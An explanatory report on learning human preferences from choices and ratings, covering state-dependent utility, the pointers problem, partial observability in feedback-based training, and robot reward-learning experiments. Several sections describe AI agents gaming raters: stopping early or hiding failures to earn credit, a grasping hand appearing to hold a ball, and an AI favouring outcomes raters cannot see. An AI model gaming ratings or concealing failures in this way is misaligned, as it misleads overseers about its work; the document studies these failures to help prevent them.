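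Partial information can move the prices the two buyers will pay in opposite directions. Suppose a laboratory test convinces both that the chance is 30%. Buyer A will then pay 50 + 0.3 × 500 = 200, and buyer B will pay 50 + 0.3 × 100 = 80. An agent that took the original price of 100 as a measure of how much each buyer likes the picture would be wrong about both.

A common shortcut is to assume that people's beliefs match the real probabilities, which economists call rational expectations. If half of such pictures are genuine, an agent that assumes this would conclude that both buyers put a premium of 100 on a genuine one. This is right for B and 400 too low for A. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a paper on inferring preferences and beliefs from behaviour, warns that when the assumption is wrong, the estimated preferences can be wrong even though the model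 fits the behaviour perfectly.

The certificate works because it replaces two unknown beliefs with one known belief, leaving only the premium to find. Lu (2019), in *Bayesian Identification*, proves more generally that researchers can recover both beliefs and utilities by observing how often people choose each option under two levels of information, one strictly more informative than the other.

### A bet does not always reveal a belief

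Offering each buyer a ticket that pays 10 if the picture is genuine seems to be an easier way to tell them apart. Buyer A should pay up to 1 for it and buyer B up to 5. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proposed in 1937 that the bets people are willing to make reveal how probable they think an event is.

But this works only if 10 is worth as much to the buyer when the picture is genuine as when it is not. That is plausible for a small bet on a picture, but much less so for a bet on one's own health. Someone might be indifferent between receiving £100 if they fall ill next year and receiving £100 if they stay well. This could mean that they think illness has a 50% chance and find money equally useful either way. It could also mean that they think the chance is one in three and find money twice as useful when ill, since 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1.

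Decision theorists call this the problem of state-dependent utility, because the worth of the same payment depends on the state of the world. Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives a short proof that it arises for anyone who maximises expected utility and can't influence which state occurs. Let p(s) be the probability of state s and u(x) the utility of payment x. For any other probabilities q(s), as long as none of the probabilities is zero,

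p(s) × u(x) = q(s) × [p(s)/q(s)] × u(x)

So an observer can replace the person's probabilities with almost any others if they also multiply the utility in each state by p(s)/q(s). Every option keeps the same expected utility, so every choice stays the same. Savage's theory appears to find a person's one true set of probabilities from their choices, but only because it assumes by convention that utility does not vary with the state. As Baccelli points out, the choices don't support that convention.

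This problem can sometimes be solved. The economist Jacques Drèze studied people who can influence the event, such as someone who can lower their chance of illness by exercising. The probabilities then change with what is at stake, and a correction that works for one choice may fail for another. Under some further assumptions, this lets an observer find the true probabilities. Baccelli shows that under the same assumptions, observers can sometimes also identify the beliefs of people who have no such influence but don't maximise expected utility. An example is people who judge each option by the worst of several probabilities they consider possible. For people who do maximise expected utility and can't influence the event, ordinary choices are not enough. An observer could also ask people what they believe, but economists who insist on using choices alone rule this out.

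The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong makes a still more general argument, which treats the whole process by which a person gets from wants to actions as unknown. Someone who wants to be healthy and always picks the best way to achieve it behaves exactly like someone who wants to be ill and always picks the worst way. Preferring the simplest explanation does not help, because the absurd explanation is barely longer than the sensible one. One commenter objected that everyday facts rule out the absurd versions, since people who pick up a kitchen knife nearly always make a sandwich rather than stab themselves. Armstrong agreed that such assumptions rule out many explanations but replied that a great many wrong ones remain. Both are right. In practice, the less absurd explanations cause the trouble, because buyers A and B are both sensible people, and neither is as easy to reject as a shopper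 who wants to be poisoned.

### Why uncertainty can also help

Laidlaw and Russell (2021) prove in *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* that uncertainty can also make preferences easier to infer. In their example, an official must decide whether to quarantine a traveller. If a perfectly accurate test is negative, no official would quarantine the traveller, so the decision reveals nothing about the official's priorities. If the traveller has some symptoms and no test result, officials who care more about public health will decide differently from those who care more about freedom of movement.

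They study decisions with two options, where one option is correct but the person may not know which. The person acts when the probability that acting is correct, q, reaches a threshold c:

act if q ≥ c, where c = (cost of acting wrongly) / (cost of acting wrongly + cost of failing to act)

In the breakfast example, wasting fresh milk costs 13 points and serving spoiled milk costs 97, which is where the threshold of about 12% comes from. If an observer sees a household that knows the chance of spoilage serve a carton at 10% and throw one away at 15%, then c lies between those figures. Serving spoiled milk must be between 5.7 and 9 times as bad as wasting fresh milk. (The true ratio is about 7.5.)

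By contrast, a household that has read every date will serve all the fresh milk and throw away all the spoiled milk, whether a bad serving is twice as bad as a wasted carton or a thousand times as bad. Laidlaw and Russell prove that no method can reliably find c from decisions made with certainty, however many there are. This is why the robot learned from such a household that people refuse spoiled milk, but not how much they mind it.

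To find c to within a margin ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, it is enough to observe

ln(2/δ) / (d × ε)

decisions, where d measures how often cases fall close to the threshold. If the chances of spoilage were spread evenly between 0 and 100%, so that d = 1, then 74 decisions would place the threshold within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. If cases near the threshold were only a tenth as common, it would take 738.

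The person does not have to use all the evidence. A hurried doctor in an emergency room might look only at blood pressure and heart rate when deciding whether to treat someone for a heart attack. If the observer knows which facts the doctor uses, the same formula applies. If not, the observer may still be able to recover the doctor's priorities, but needs to see more decisions and make a further technical assumption.

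This result is consistent with the buyer example, where uncertainty was the whole problem, because Laidlaw and Russell assume that the person and the observer both know the true probabilities. An observer who knew that buyer A put the chance at 10% could calculate the premium as 50/0.1 = 500. In general, choices reveal a combination of probability and utility. De Finetti took the utility of money as given and solved for the probability, while Laidlaw and Russell take the probability as given and solve for the costs of mistakes. Someone who knows neither can't solve for both without further evidence, such as the buyers' reactions to a certificate.

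Their theorem also requires that each person minimises expected loss, and that the loss depends only on what the person did and what would have been correct. The second requirement is easy to relax. If a household minds wasting a full carton more than a nearly empty one, the observer can group the records by how full the carton was and estimate a threshold for each group.

The assumption about probabilities is harder to do without. Suppose the household worries too much about its fridge and thinks the chance of spoilage is 12% when it is 4%. An observer who uses the real figure will see the household start throwing milk away at 4% and conclude that it considers a bad serving 24 times as bad as a wasted carton. That conclusion would fit every decision the household made, even though the true ratio is 7.5.

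The assumption is safest when the observer can tell what the person has seen. Once the student had looked behind the building, the observer knew what he believed was there, so his turning back showed that he preferred the Korean truck to the Lebanese one. A household robot could similarly record whether someone looked at the date before pouring the milk. But when raters see only part of an outcome, even a perfect record of what they saw leaves some guesswork, because they may make their own assumptions about the rest.

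## Raters who see only part of the outcome

Suppose an AI shows someone pictures from several possible worlds and asks which worlds are better. In one of them, a genocide is taking place in a country that gets little attention. None of the pictures show it, so the person ranks that world about as high as a peaceful one. The pictures from some other worlds include news photographs of mass graves, and the person ranks those worlds low. The AI may conclude that people dislike seeing mass graves in the news, and it may then favour worlds where mass killings go unreported.

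The example comes from John Wentworth's AI safety essay *The Pointers Problem* (2020). The person in the example is honest and makes no mistake about the pictures, but may never learn the fact that matters.

### Wanting things one will never see

Wentworth claims that people care about the actual state of the world, not their own estimate of it. For example, someone might pay to have their name etched on a plaque on a spacecraft leaving the solar system. If a worker leaves the name off, the customer may never find out, but they wanted the name to be there, and it isn't. The objection that an unnoticed omission does no harm is fairly plausible for the plaque but not at all plausible for the genocide.

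In the notation of the milk example, the customer cares about u(a, z), but a rating can reflect only the average of u(a, z) over the states z that the rater thinks possible. Ratings alone give an AI no reason to improve z rather than make the rater believe that z is better than it is, because either can raise that average.

Having people rank descriptions of the AI's possible actions instead of pictures fails for three reasons, according to Wentworth. People can't work through all the consequences of an action, their understanding of the world may be too inaccurate to predict them, and they may lack the concepts to understand some actions at all. A premodern thinker, for example, could not have ranked proposals for genetic engineering.

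Watching what people do is no substitute either. Most people would prefer strangers on the other side of the world to be happy, but hardly anything they do affects those strangers, so their choices provide little evidence of how much they care.

### When the AI has no such concept

Another difficulty would remain even if the AI could show people everything. People care about things like happiness and illness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call these latent variables, meaning that a model uses them to explain observations but nobody observes them directly. A more accurate model of the world might not contain the same variables. If the AI adopts the person's model, it may predict badly, but if it uses its own, nothing in that model may correspond to what the person wants.

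Abram Demski's 2021 follow-up to *The Pointers Problem* distinguishes this mismatch from several problems that people often confuse with it. One is that people can't evaluate complicated outcomes well, as with the pictures. Another is that many different values fit the same behaviour, as Armstrong argued. A third is that an AI told to satisfy people's values might change those values into ones that are easier to satisfy.

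Demski illustrates the mismatch with depression. People talk about it as a single underlying condition, but many psychologists think it is a set of symptoms that reinforce one another. Suppose an AI understands all those links in detail and has no separate variable for depression. People still want it to get rid of depression, and it should not just convince them that it has. It would also do a poor job if it used their cruder model. Wentworth suggests translating between the two models as faithfully as possible. Demski doubts that a good translation always exists, and wants the AI to recognise when there isn't one.

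Demski proposes instead that the AI use models which people themselves believe track the things they care about. People could come to believe that an AI's estimates are more accurate than their own, just as a patient may trust an outstanding psychiatrist's judgment of how depressed they are more than their own. The AI's estimate should match the truth, because an AI that aimed to match the person's estimate could succeed by fooling them. This seems like the right aim, but people's trust in the AI would also rest on what they can see of it, so they could misjudge its accuracy just as they misjudge the outcomes. Demski's partial answer is that they can examine the AI's design as well as its results.

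Many of the objections readers raised to the two essays were about ghosts. Wentworth had asked what an AI should do for someone who wants ghosts to be happy if there are no ghosts. Demski accepts the obvious answer, nothing, for this simple case but describes a harder one, in which people base their whole morality, including honesty and not murdering relatives, on pleasing the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might keep the rules and drop the explanation, drop the rules too, or try to work out which rules they would have held anyway. They might not trust their own first reaction, in which case an AI that only predicted that reaction would not give them what they want.

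One commenter thought this contrived, because most of a person's values don't depend on ghosts and they would still protect their family if ghosts didn't exist. Another pointed out that the problem also arises in less extreme cases. People who light incense for ghosts may also do it out of custom, or because they like incense. Their past behaviour fits all three motives, so an AI that knows there are no ghosts still has to decide whether to light it.

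A reviewer of Wentworth's essay made the more constructive criticism that the essay treats people's picture of the world as fixed, when people learn. The reviewer suggested that the AI should start from the person's preferences and initial beliefs, then update those beliefs on evidence the person doesn't have. This works well for milk, where the robot uses the household's idea of spoiled milk and reads the date itself. It is less clear what the AI should do when the evidence undermines the person's idea, as it may with the idea of depression.

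An advanced AI will probably understand what people mean by "depression" or "happy", but understanding doesn't help if training rewards something else. An AI trained to get high ratings may infer exactly what the rater wanted, and also that the rater won't notice if it is missing.

### Looking good and proving it

*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which an AI was learning to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand while people judged videos of its attempts. Sometimes the hand was only in front of the ball, but the camera angle made it appear to be holding the ball. The evaluators approved these attempts and so unintentionally rewarded the wrong behaviour.

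Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, worked out the mathematics of such cases. Let s be everything that happens in one run of a task and o the part that the rater observes. The return, G(s), is the total worth of the run. The rater's belief, B(s | o), is the probability that they give to s after observing o. To the rater, the run therefore looks worth

apparent return = sum over all s of B(s | o) × G(s)

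The rater compares runs according to the Bradley–Terry formula, with each run's apparent return as its score. The usual learning method assumes that the rater saw everything, so it treats the apparent return as the actual return. Given enough comparisons, it gives the highest rank to the policy (the rule for choosing actions) that looks best to the rater.

In one of their examples, an agent installs software while the rater reads only a log. Installing the first package is worth 1 point. The agent can then stop or try to install a second package, which we can suppose works half the time. If it works, the whole run is worth 6 points, and if it fails, the run is worth 0. The log records failures, but a successful second install appears only if the agent produces a detailed report. The rater finds these reports tiresome, so suppose that producing one lowers the run's value by 1 point. If the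 log shows only the first package, the rater can't tell whether the agent installed the second without a report or never tried.

Let t be the probability that the rater assigns to a quiet success. The rater then values a silent log at 6t + 1 × (1 − t) = 1 + 5t. These are the average returns for a trusting rater (t = 90%) and a distrustful one (t = 10%).

| What the agent does after the first package | True average | Looks like, to the trusting rater | Looks like, to the distrustful rater |
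|---|---|---|---|
| Tries the second quietly | 3 | 2.75 | 0.75 |
| Tries the second and reports in detail | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Stops | 1 | 5.5 | 1.5 |

Trying quietly is best. But an agent that learns from the trusting rater will stop after the first package and get credit for the second. An agent that learns from the distrustful rater will write reports that nobody wants to read.

No amount of trust gives the right answer here. When the agent tries quietly, half of the runs end in a silent log and half in a visible failure worth 0, so trying always looks half as good as stopping. The agent will stop if t is above 30% and write reports if it is below. Lang and colleagues ran simulations with various values of t and of the penalty for a report, and the agents switched where the theory predicted in all but four cases.

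They define the two failures by comparison with a truly optimal policy. A run's overestimation error is the amount by which its apparent return exceeds its true return, or zero if it doesn't, and its underestimation error is the reverse. A policy shows "deceptive inflation" if, compared with the optimal policy, it has a higher average overestimation error and looks better to the rater. Stopping does this with the trusting rater, who overestimates it by 4.5 points. An agent can meet this definition just by doing whatever gets the higher score, without intending to deceive anyone.

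A policy shows "overjustification" if it has a lower average underestimation error than the optimal policy but achieves less. The detailed reports are an example with the distrustful rater, who would otherwise underestimate the agent by 2.25 points. Lang and colleagues compare this to a PhD student who has an hour a week with an adviser and spends all of it going through last week's work. The adviser is better informed, but they have no time left to discuss what to do next.

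They prove that one of these failures has to occur whenever a policy looks best but isn't, and the truly best policy doesn't look best. The proof is short. By definition,

apparent average = true average + average overestimation − average underestimation

The policy that looks best has a higher apparent average but a lower true average than the truly best policy. It must therefore have more overestimation, less underestimation, or both. The theorem assumes that what happened completely determines what the rater sees, with no random noise in the log.

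The same reasoning applies to an agent that can keep its failures out of the record. If the rater isn't suspicious enough of gaps in the record, hiding failures looks like the best policy. If the rater is too suspicious, an agent that sensibly declines a job likely to fail will look as though it has hidden a failure. It may get a better rating by attempting the job openly and failing.

The gap between apparent and true averages would vanish if the rater knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly. Such a rater would know that a silent log from an agent that always stops is worth 1, and would not need to read it. Lang and colleagues call such a rater unrealistic, but the idea helps explain the trusting rater's error. The trusting rater's 90% belief might be reasonable for the agents they have seen before. It becomes wrong when training changes the agent's behaviour and the belief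 stays the same.

### Working back from the rater's beliefs

If the learner knows what the rater believed, it can try to correct for it. Suppose it knows that the trusting rater is 90% sure that a silent log means success. Let x be the worth of a run that quietly installs both packages and y the worth of one that stops after the first. The silent log looks worth 5.5, so

0.9x + 0.1y = 5.5

The true values, x = 6 and y = 1, satisfy this equation. So do x = 5 and y = 10, which would make stopping the best thing to do.

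Other comparisons can provide the missing information. Suppose runs that try the second package without having installed the first, and fail visibly, are worth −1, while runs that install the first package and then fail visibly are worth 0. If a run's return is the sum of the values of its steps, the difference of 1 must come from the first package. Setting the value of a run that installs nothing to 0 gives y = 1, and so x = (5.5 − 0.1)/0.9 = 6. These are the true values, and the learner has recovered them even though the rater never saw a quiet success.

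Lang and colleagues prove when this is possible in general. Suppose we add some amount G′(s) to the return of every run. The rater's choices stay the same if, for each observation o,

sum over all s of B(s | o) × G′(s) = 0

since the apparent returns are then unchanged. If no G′ other than zero satisfies this and could also arise from adding up rewards for individual steps, the choices determine the return completely, apart from a constant that makes no difference to which policy is best. Otherwise some ambiguity remains, however many comparisons the learner collects.

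The ambiguity remains in their example of concealed failures. A successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent had arranged to hide a failure, so the rater's choices reveal only an average value for the two kinds of success. If the rater thinks the two equally likely, the choices fit the true value of 11 for each, but they also fit 0 for a success without the arrangement and 22 for a success with it. A learner that settled on the second pair of values would hide failures whenever it could, even with a perfect model of the rater.

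Lang and colleagues tried the correction in four simulated cases where the usual method had failed, and it found the best policy in three. They attribute one of those successes to luck, because their theory showed that the raters' choices were not enough to determine the answer. These results show that the idea can work with simulated raters whose beliefs the researchers had set.

Nobody will know a real rater's beliefs exactly. Lang and colleagues also prove that, if no ambiguity remains, small enough errors in the assumed beliefs lead to only small errors in the inferred return. How small they need to be depends on the rater. If the learner assumes 80% for the trusting rater instead of 90%, it gets x ≈ 6.6 instead of 6 and still prefers to install quietly. The distrustful rater hardly believes in quiet successes, so this rater's feedback reveals little about what they are worth, and the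 same error matters more. This rater values a silent log at 1.5, so if the learner assumes 20% instead of 10%, it gets x = (1.5 − 0.8)/0.2 = 3.5. Trying quietly then seems to be worth only 1.75 on average, and the learner goes back to writing reports.

### What the rater noticed

Lang and Forré assume that people judge by features, such as whether a program is simple or contains a security flaw. This is more realistic than assuming that a rater assigns probabilities to every possible run of a complicated task. The true worth of an item is the sum, over all features, of how strongly the feature is present times how much the rater likes it. The rating is the same sum, but it uses the rater's belief about how strongly each feature is present.

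Suppose a rater gives 1 point to a working program without noticing its security flaw. If they miss the flaw in every program that has one, their ratings don't show how much they mind flaws, and a learner could fit the ratings perfectly while rewarding flaws. But if they notice the flaw in one other working program and give it −9, the flaw must be worth −10. The learner can then correct the first rating to −9, even though the rater still thinks that program is fine.

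In general, the learner can recover the true worth of every item if every feature combination that can really occur is a weighted sum of combinations the rater believed they saw. The rater may misjudge some items badly, as long as the learner knows what the rater missed and other items supply the missing information. With four features, four well-chosen items can be enough, and prior knowledge can reduce that number. In one example, a learner needs only three stories to work out a child's tastes because it already knows that children who like scary stories dislike moral lessons to the same degree.

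For this to work, the learner has to know which features matter to the rater, which ones each item really has, and which ones the rater noticed. Lang and Forré prove that the learner can use a different set of features instead of the rater's if that set can represent every pattern of true worth and ratings that the rater's features can, and leaves no ambiguity of its own. The first condition holds, for example, if the rater's features are weighted sums of the learner's, both as they really are and as the rater believes them to be.

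This is a precise version of the translation Wentworth wanted. An AI with no variable for depression could still learn how much people mind it if some weighted sum of the symptoms it represents matched what people call depression. If no such sum exists, Demski's worry about bad translations still applies. Lang and Forré suggest that the internal features of large pretrained models may be rich enough for such translations, but leave testing this to future work.

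### When the learner is guessing too

In these examples the learner knew what had really happened, but often it doesn't. An assistant talking to a user sees only text, while the user's goals and beliefs stay hidden and change during the conversation. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (Zolnouri and Cayci, 2026) studies a learner that updates its probabilities for the hidden state after each observation, using a model of how the state changes and what observations each state produces. The learner has learned that model from data, so the model is slightly wrong, and every update can introduce a new error.

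Their first result gives a condition under which these errors don't build up. Let k measure how far the possible next states overlap when the process starts from different current states, and let m measure how far different states produce the same observations. Both run from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (complete overlap), and both refer to the worst case. Define

α = (1 − k) × (4 − 3m)

If α is below 1, the expected error in the learner's probabilities after n steps is at most

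c × (1 − αⁿ) / (1 − α)

where c bounds the error that the faulty model adds at each step. With k = 0.8 and m = 0.6, for example, α is 0.44 and the expected error never exceeds about 1.8c. Old errors fade because the state keeps changing in ways that make its past less relevant.

That suits a user's mood better than most of the hidden facts in this report. A picture's painter never changes, so k = 0 and α is at least 1 whatever the observations. Milk is nearly as difficult, because spoiled milk stays spoiled. The errors may still be manageable in such cases, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that. Zolnouri and Cayci acknowledge that their condition can be too strict when states change slowly or almost predictably.

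Their second result shows how these errors affect the preferences that the learner infers. The total error is at most the sum of three parts. The first comes from having a limited number of comparisons, the second from the faulty model of the hidden state, and the third from a correction that keeps the calculation stable when the comparisons provide little information about some feature. A hundred times as many comparisons would cut the first part to about a tenth but would not directly reduce the other two. Those shrink roughly with the square root of the error in the learner's probabilities, so halving them requires cutting that error to about a quarter. The real error may be smaller than this limit, but beyond some point a developer who wants a better guarantee has to improve the model of the hidden state rather than pay for more ratings.

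Zolnouri and Cayci also assume that the people making the comparisons judge as if they had the right probabilities for the hidden state, and that only the learner's probabilities are wrong. The trusting rater, who is 90% sure that a silent log means success when the agent has in fact stopped, violates that assumption. A learner with a perfect model of the software could still infer from this rater's choices that stopping is worth 5.5.

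## The feeding robot that could not see the food

The learner may lack relevant information even when the rater sees everything. In a simulation from 2022, a robot arm had to feed a patient with a spoon. The comparisons it learned from depended partly on where the food ended up, but the learner had no record of the food. After training, the robot moved the spoon close to the patient's mouth and spilled the food.

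In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) produced the comparisons with a program that had access to the true reward. That reward depended on, among other things, how close the spoon was to the mouth and how much food went into the mouth or onto the floor. The researchers fitted a reward model to the comparisons, trained the robot to maximise the model's score, and counted how often the robot succeeded.

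| What the robot learned from | Average true reward | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Learned reward, all relevant facts visible | 126 | 97.3% |
| Learned reward, food not visible | −121 | 4.0% |
| True reward, food not visible to the robot | 129 | 99.0% |

The third robot could not see the food either, but it succeeded 99% of the time. Its reward fell whenever it spilled something during training, so it could learn to move in a way that kept the food on the spoon, presumably by holding the spoon level. The task was therefore possible without seeing the food, and the fault was in the learned reward.

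### Where the missing weight goes

A learner that lacks the deciding fact has to average over comparisons that seem to conflict, and it also attributes the fact's influence to whatever features correlate with it. Tien and colleagues found that the model that couldn't see the food put more weight on one of the arm's joint angles and on two parts of the action, none of which affected the true reward. It also put more weight on one component of the distance between spoon and mouth, which does affect the reward.

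To see how this happens, suppose that keeping the food on the spoon is worth 10 points. In the recorded runs, the food stays on 80% of the time when the robot's elbow is high and 30% of the time when it is low. The elbow itself is worth nothing. In an ordinary linear regression that leaves out the food, z, the weight on the elbow, x, comes out as

fitted weight on x = true weight on x + (worth of z) × cov(x, z) / var(x)

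If x and z are each 1 or 0, the last fraction is the difference between the two rates, 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, so the fitted weight is 0 + 10 × 0.5 = 5 points for a high elbow. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias. A reward model fitted to comparisons won't follow the formula exactly, but it can go wrong in the same way.

The 5 points for a high elbow are a reasonable guide to the recorded runs, where a high elbow is a sign that the food stayed on the spoon. But they are a bad thing to maximise, because the robot can earn them by raising its elbow while tipping the spoon, a combination the recorded runs may hardly ever show.

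In the experiment, the recorded runs came from an expert program that replaced anywhere from none to all of its actions with random ones. Random movements spill food and put the arm in odd positions, which is probably why joint angles predicted spills.

A reward model can still fail when it sees every relevant fact. In a separate experiment by Tien and colleagues with nothing hidden and 52,326 comparisons, the model predicted 97.6% of new comparisons correctly, yet the robot fed the patient only 60.3% of the time. In nearly all the recorded runs, the robot had approached the mouth from the front. The model had learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so a spoon behind the patient's head scored better than one in the mouth. The researchers also collected new comparisons on the robot's latest behaviour for 50 rounds, but the robot still performed poorly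 even though the model's test error remained very low.

### Robots that lose their place

The reward model in that simulation was a small network with a short list of inputs. Newer reward models take video as input, but video can also leave out the deciding fact. *ProgressCompass* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, September 2026) tested models that estimate a robot's progress on a task from 0 to 100. Developers use these estimates as rewards and to detect when a robot is stuck.

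In one task, the robot has to move each of several red blocks to a green mat and then back to where that block started. While the robot is carrying a block back, the picture does not show which mat the block started on, but someone who has watched from the beginning knows whether the block is going to the right place.

A model that reads only the current picture must give identical pictures the same answer. If two identical pictures come from 20% and 80% of the way through a task, any single answer is wrong by at least 30 points on average. This is the same problem as giving one score to two different cartons of milk, and Zhang and colleagues prove a general version of it. In one video, a robot pressed the same button eight times and the model gave nearly the same value after every press.

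The researchers tested five models on 120 videos of 24 tasks, chosen because the current picture was not enough. In the first test, each model received only the overall instruction. In the second, the researchers told it which step was under way, including any facts it needed from earlier, and where that step began on the scale. In the third, they still described the step correctly, but each model had to start from its own estimate of where the previous step had ended. These are the average errors in points.

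| Model | No context | Correct context | Correct step, model's own starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robo-Dopamine | 15.6 | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| ProgressLM | 18.0 | 4.2 | 16.7 |
| VLAC | 24.4 | 4.5 | 17.1 |
| RoboMeter | 25.4 | 4.9 | 11.4 |
| TOPReward | 31.0 | 6.7 | 9.4 |

Correct context cut the errors by 77–82%, but it also revealed much of the answer. The videos contain 552 steps, an average of 4.6 per video, so a step covers about 22 points. If progress within each step is steady, a model that always answered "halfway through this step" would be wrong by only about 5.4 points. The second column therefore confirms that the models had lost track of where they were in the task, but it is weaker evidence that they judge progress well once they know where they are. The third column shows how quickly some of them lose track again.

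Some of these models still lost track even though they could read or retrieve earlier pictures from the video. So their problem was partly that they didn't use information available to them, as when a model doesn't use a date given in its prompt.

The remedy that gives the paper its name leaves the reward model unchanged and gets the context from general-purpose models that can process pictures and text. One model describes the current step and how the scene should look when it is finished. The reward model scores that step. Another model then compares pictures from the start, middle and apparent end to check whether the step is complete. This reduced RoboMeter's error from 25.4 to 9.3, without anyone marking where the steps began. The error rose to 17.5 when the checking model was not given a description of how a finished step should look.

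This works because the earlier pictures contained the missing fact. Rereading the records would not have helped the feeding robot's reward model, because they did not include the food.

### Asking for the reason

A person who sees the deciding fact can also tell the learner about it. A comparison records only which item the person chose, and a short explanation can narrow down why.

Peng, Sun and colleagues (2024) tried this with people in *Pragmatic Feature Preferences*. Participants compared mushrooms that differed in six features, such as colour, weight and smell, and some also described which features had mattered. The method treats any feature they didn't mention as irrelevant to that choice. If someone says they prefer a lightweight green mushroom to a heavy red one because of its colour, the method adds a made-up comparison in which a heavy green mushroom is preferred to a lightweight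 red one.

However, someone comparing two fresh cartons of milk may not mention freshness even if it matters to them. Peng and colleagues chose a cautious rule that only swaps values found in the pair, so swapping the freshness of two fresh cartons changes nothing. If the rule treated freshness as irrelevant everywhere, the robot would learn to serve spoiled milk.

The learner needed fewer comparisons to find an accurate reward when people gave reasons for their choices. The 12 people who gave reasons did not take significantly longer or report significantly more frustration than the 12 who only chose between mushrooms, though a moderate difference could easily go undetected in groups that small. All 36 participants followed scoring rules that the researchers had given them. The study therefore shows that people can report which parts of a known rule they used, which is easier than knowing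 why they like something.

*Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) uses reasons written in ordinary sentences, so nobody has to list the features first. In the main test, a simulated robot should handle the larger of two cubes. In each training task the larger cube is always the same colour, so a model can predict every choice from colour alone. The researchers then swap the colours.

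Their method turns each run of the robot into a list of numbers, φ, and turns the task description and the reason into similar lists, θ and ψ. The run's score is φ·θ, which means multiplying the matching numbers and adding up the results. The method splits φ into a part that points in the same direction as the reason and a remainder:

φ(along the reason) = (φ·ψ / ψ·ψ) × ψ

φ(remainder) = φ − φ(along the reason)

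Training then requires the first part to explain the person's choice. The stricter of two versions also penalises any difference between the two runs' scores that comes from the remainder.

The model cannot learn what size looks like from the words "the cube is larger" alone. If the larger cube were red in every task, the model could satisfy all these requirements by associating the reason with the color red. But the researchers trained it on several tasks together, and the larger cube was red when the robot had to pick it up and blue when it had to place it in a bin. The reason was the same in both tasks, so the model had to associate it with something the tasks shared.

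After training on these two tasks without reasons, a model judged 60% of the colour-swapped comparisons correctly for picking up and 82% for placing. A model trained with reasons and the stricter version got 82% and 94%. With four tasks, reasons helped in two, made no difference in one, and reduced accuracy from 91% to 86% in the fourth. Reasons helped more when the model was given pictures instead of a list of sizes, colours and positions. With four tasks and pictures, accuracy at picking up rose from 53% to 96%.

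Not every comparison needs a reason. The model trained on two tasks was still 78% accurate at picking up when only a quarter of the comparisons had reasons.

However, a program wrote all of these reasons, and it had access to exactly what made one run better. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real reasons may be unreliable or expensive to collect, and they tested the method only in simulation. People may also leave out what influenced them, just as the AI judges' explanations omitted the labels that had changed their verdicts.

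The feeding robot would have a more basic problem. "Because the food stayed on the spoon" is an excellent reason for a preference, but the learner has no input that records whether it did. Training would still push the model to match the reason to something in its inputs, and the best match might be a high elbow.

### Finding what the teaching left unsettled

People can give a reason only for what they noticed, and someone showing a robot how to do a task has a lot to pay attention to. Suppose a person guides a robot arm as it carries coffee across a table with a laptop on it. They keep the cup upright every time, but the arm's distance from the laptop varies widely. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been concentrating on the cup.

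Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, describe the ambiguity with a formula. Let φᵢ be the amount of feature i in a run, θᵢ how much the person cares about it, and βᵢ how carefully they attended to it. Then

P(run) ∝ exp(sum over i of βᵢ × θᵢ × φᵢ)

Only the product βᵢ × θᵢ affects what the person does, just as only the product of belief and premium affected what the two picture buyers would pay. If βᵢ is zero, any value of θᵢ fits the person's behavior.

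The robot can at least identify which features are in doubt by measuring how much each one varies across the demonstrations. Some features vary a lot in any task, so to interpret the variation, the researchers first simulate many runs in which the robot either pursues or ignores a feature. They then find the set of ignored features that would make the observed variation most probable. A language model removes features it classifies as irrelevant to the task, such as the distance to an apple.

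The robot can't tell from high variation whether the person was indifferent or distracted, so it has to ask. In the first version, it names the feature it is uncertain about, such as the distance to the laptop, and requests more demonstrations. Twelve people tried this with a real arm. On a scale where the gap between the worst and best available runs is 100 points, the learned behaviour improved by 2.1 points when the robot named the feature. It got worse by 1.8 points when the robot only asked for more demonstrations, and by 1.6 when it first showed what it had learned. The difference is clear but small, and in this study the robot always named the right feature.

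Asking for another demonstration means asking the person to repeat a task they have already found difficult. *Asking Smarter Questions* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) instead has the robot show two possible runs and ask which is better. Before asking, the robot revises its estimates of how much each feature matters to the person. It keeps the estimates that the demonstrations taught well, discards the unsettled ones, and assumes that irrelevant features have weights near zero. It then picks the pair of runs for which the person's answer should reduce its uncertainty most. Because the remaining uncertainty is mainly about the unsettled features, the chosen runs tend to differ in those.

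Without this adjustment, the robot starts with a wrong but fairly confident estimate and uses its first questions to correct it. Across 20 simulated set-ups, the adjustment improved the result by an average of 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement was 30.8%, after four questions, when it was uncertain both how far the robot should keep a utensil from a person and whether it could point the utensil at them.

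The researchers then had 12 people answer ten questions per task with the adjustment, a sentence naming the feature to focus on, both, or neither. The adjustment and the sentence helped by about the same amount, and using both worked best. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer. But a simulated teacher had given the demonstrations, and the researchers supplied the correct diagnosis, so the study did not test whether the robot could find the gaps in a real person's teaching. A wrong diagnosis can make the robot discard a good estimate.

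Telling people to concentrate on one feature also has a drawback. One participant wasn't sure how much to prioritise that feature over the others. In simulations with one unsettled feature, the instruction helped for the first few questions and then made the results worse. The answers showed that the robot should stay away from the laptop, but not how much that mattered compared with keeping the cup upright. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the instruction as the robot learns, but don't say when to do so.

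The language model's filter is another weak point. The model is instructed to keep a feature only if a typical person would expect ignoring it to have a clearly bad outcome, and to drop the feature if this is unclear. So even if someone has an unusual reason to protect the apple, the robot starts out nearly certain that the apple doesn't matter.

### When the feature is not on the list

Measuring how much each feature varies can't reveal a feature the robot doesn't measure. Merker and colleagues assume a list of candidate features already exists and mention three ways to get one. Developers can write it by hand, a language model can propose it from a description of the task, or the robot can learn new features from people.

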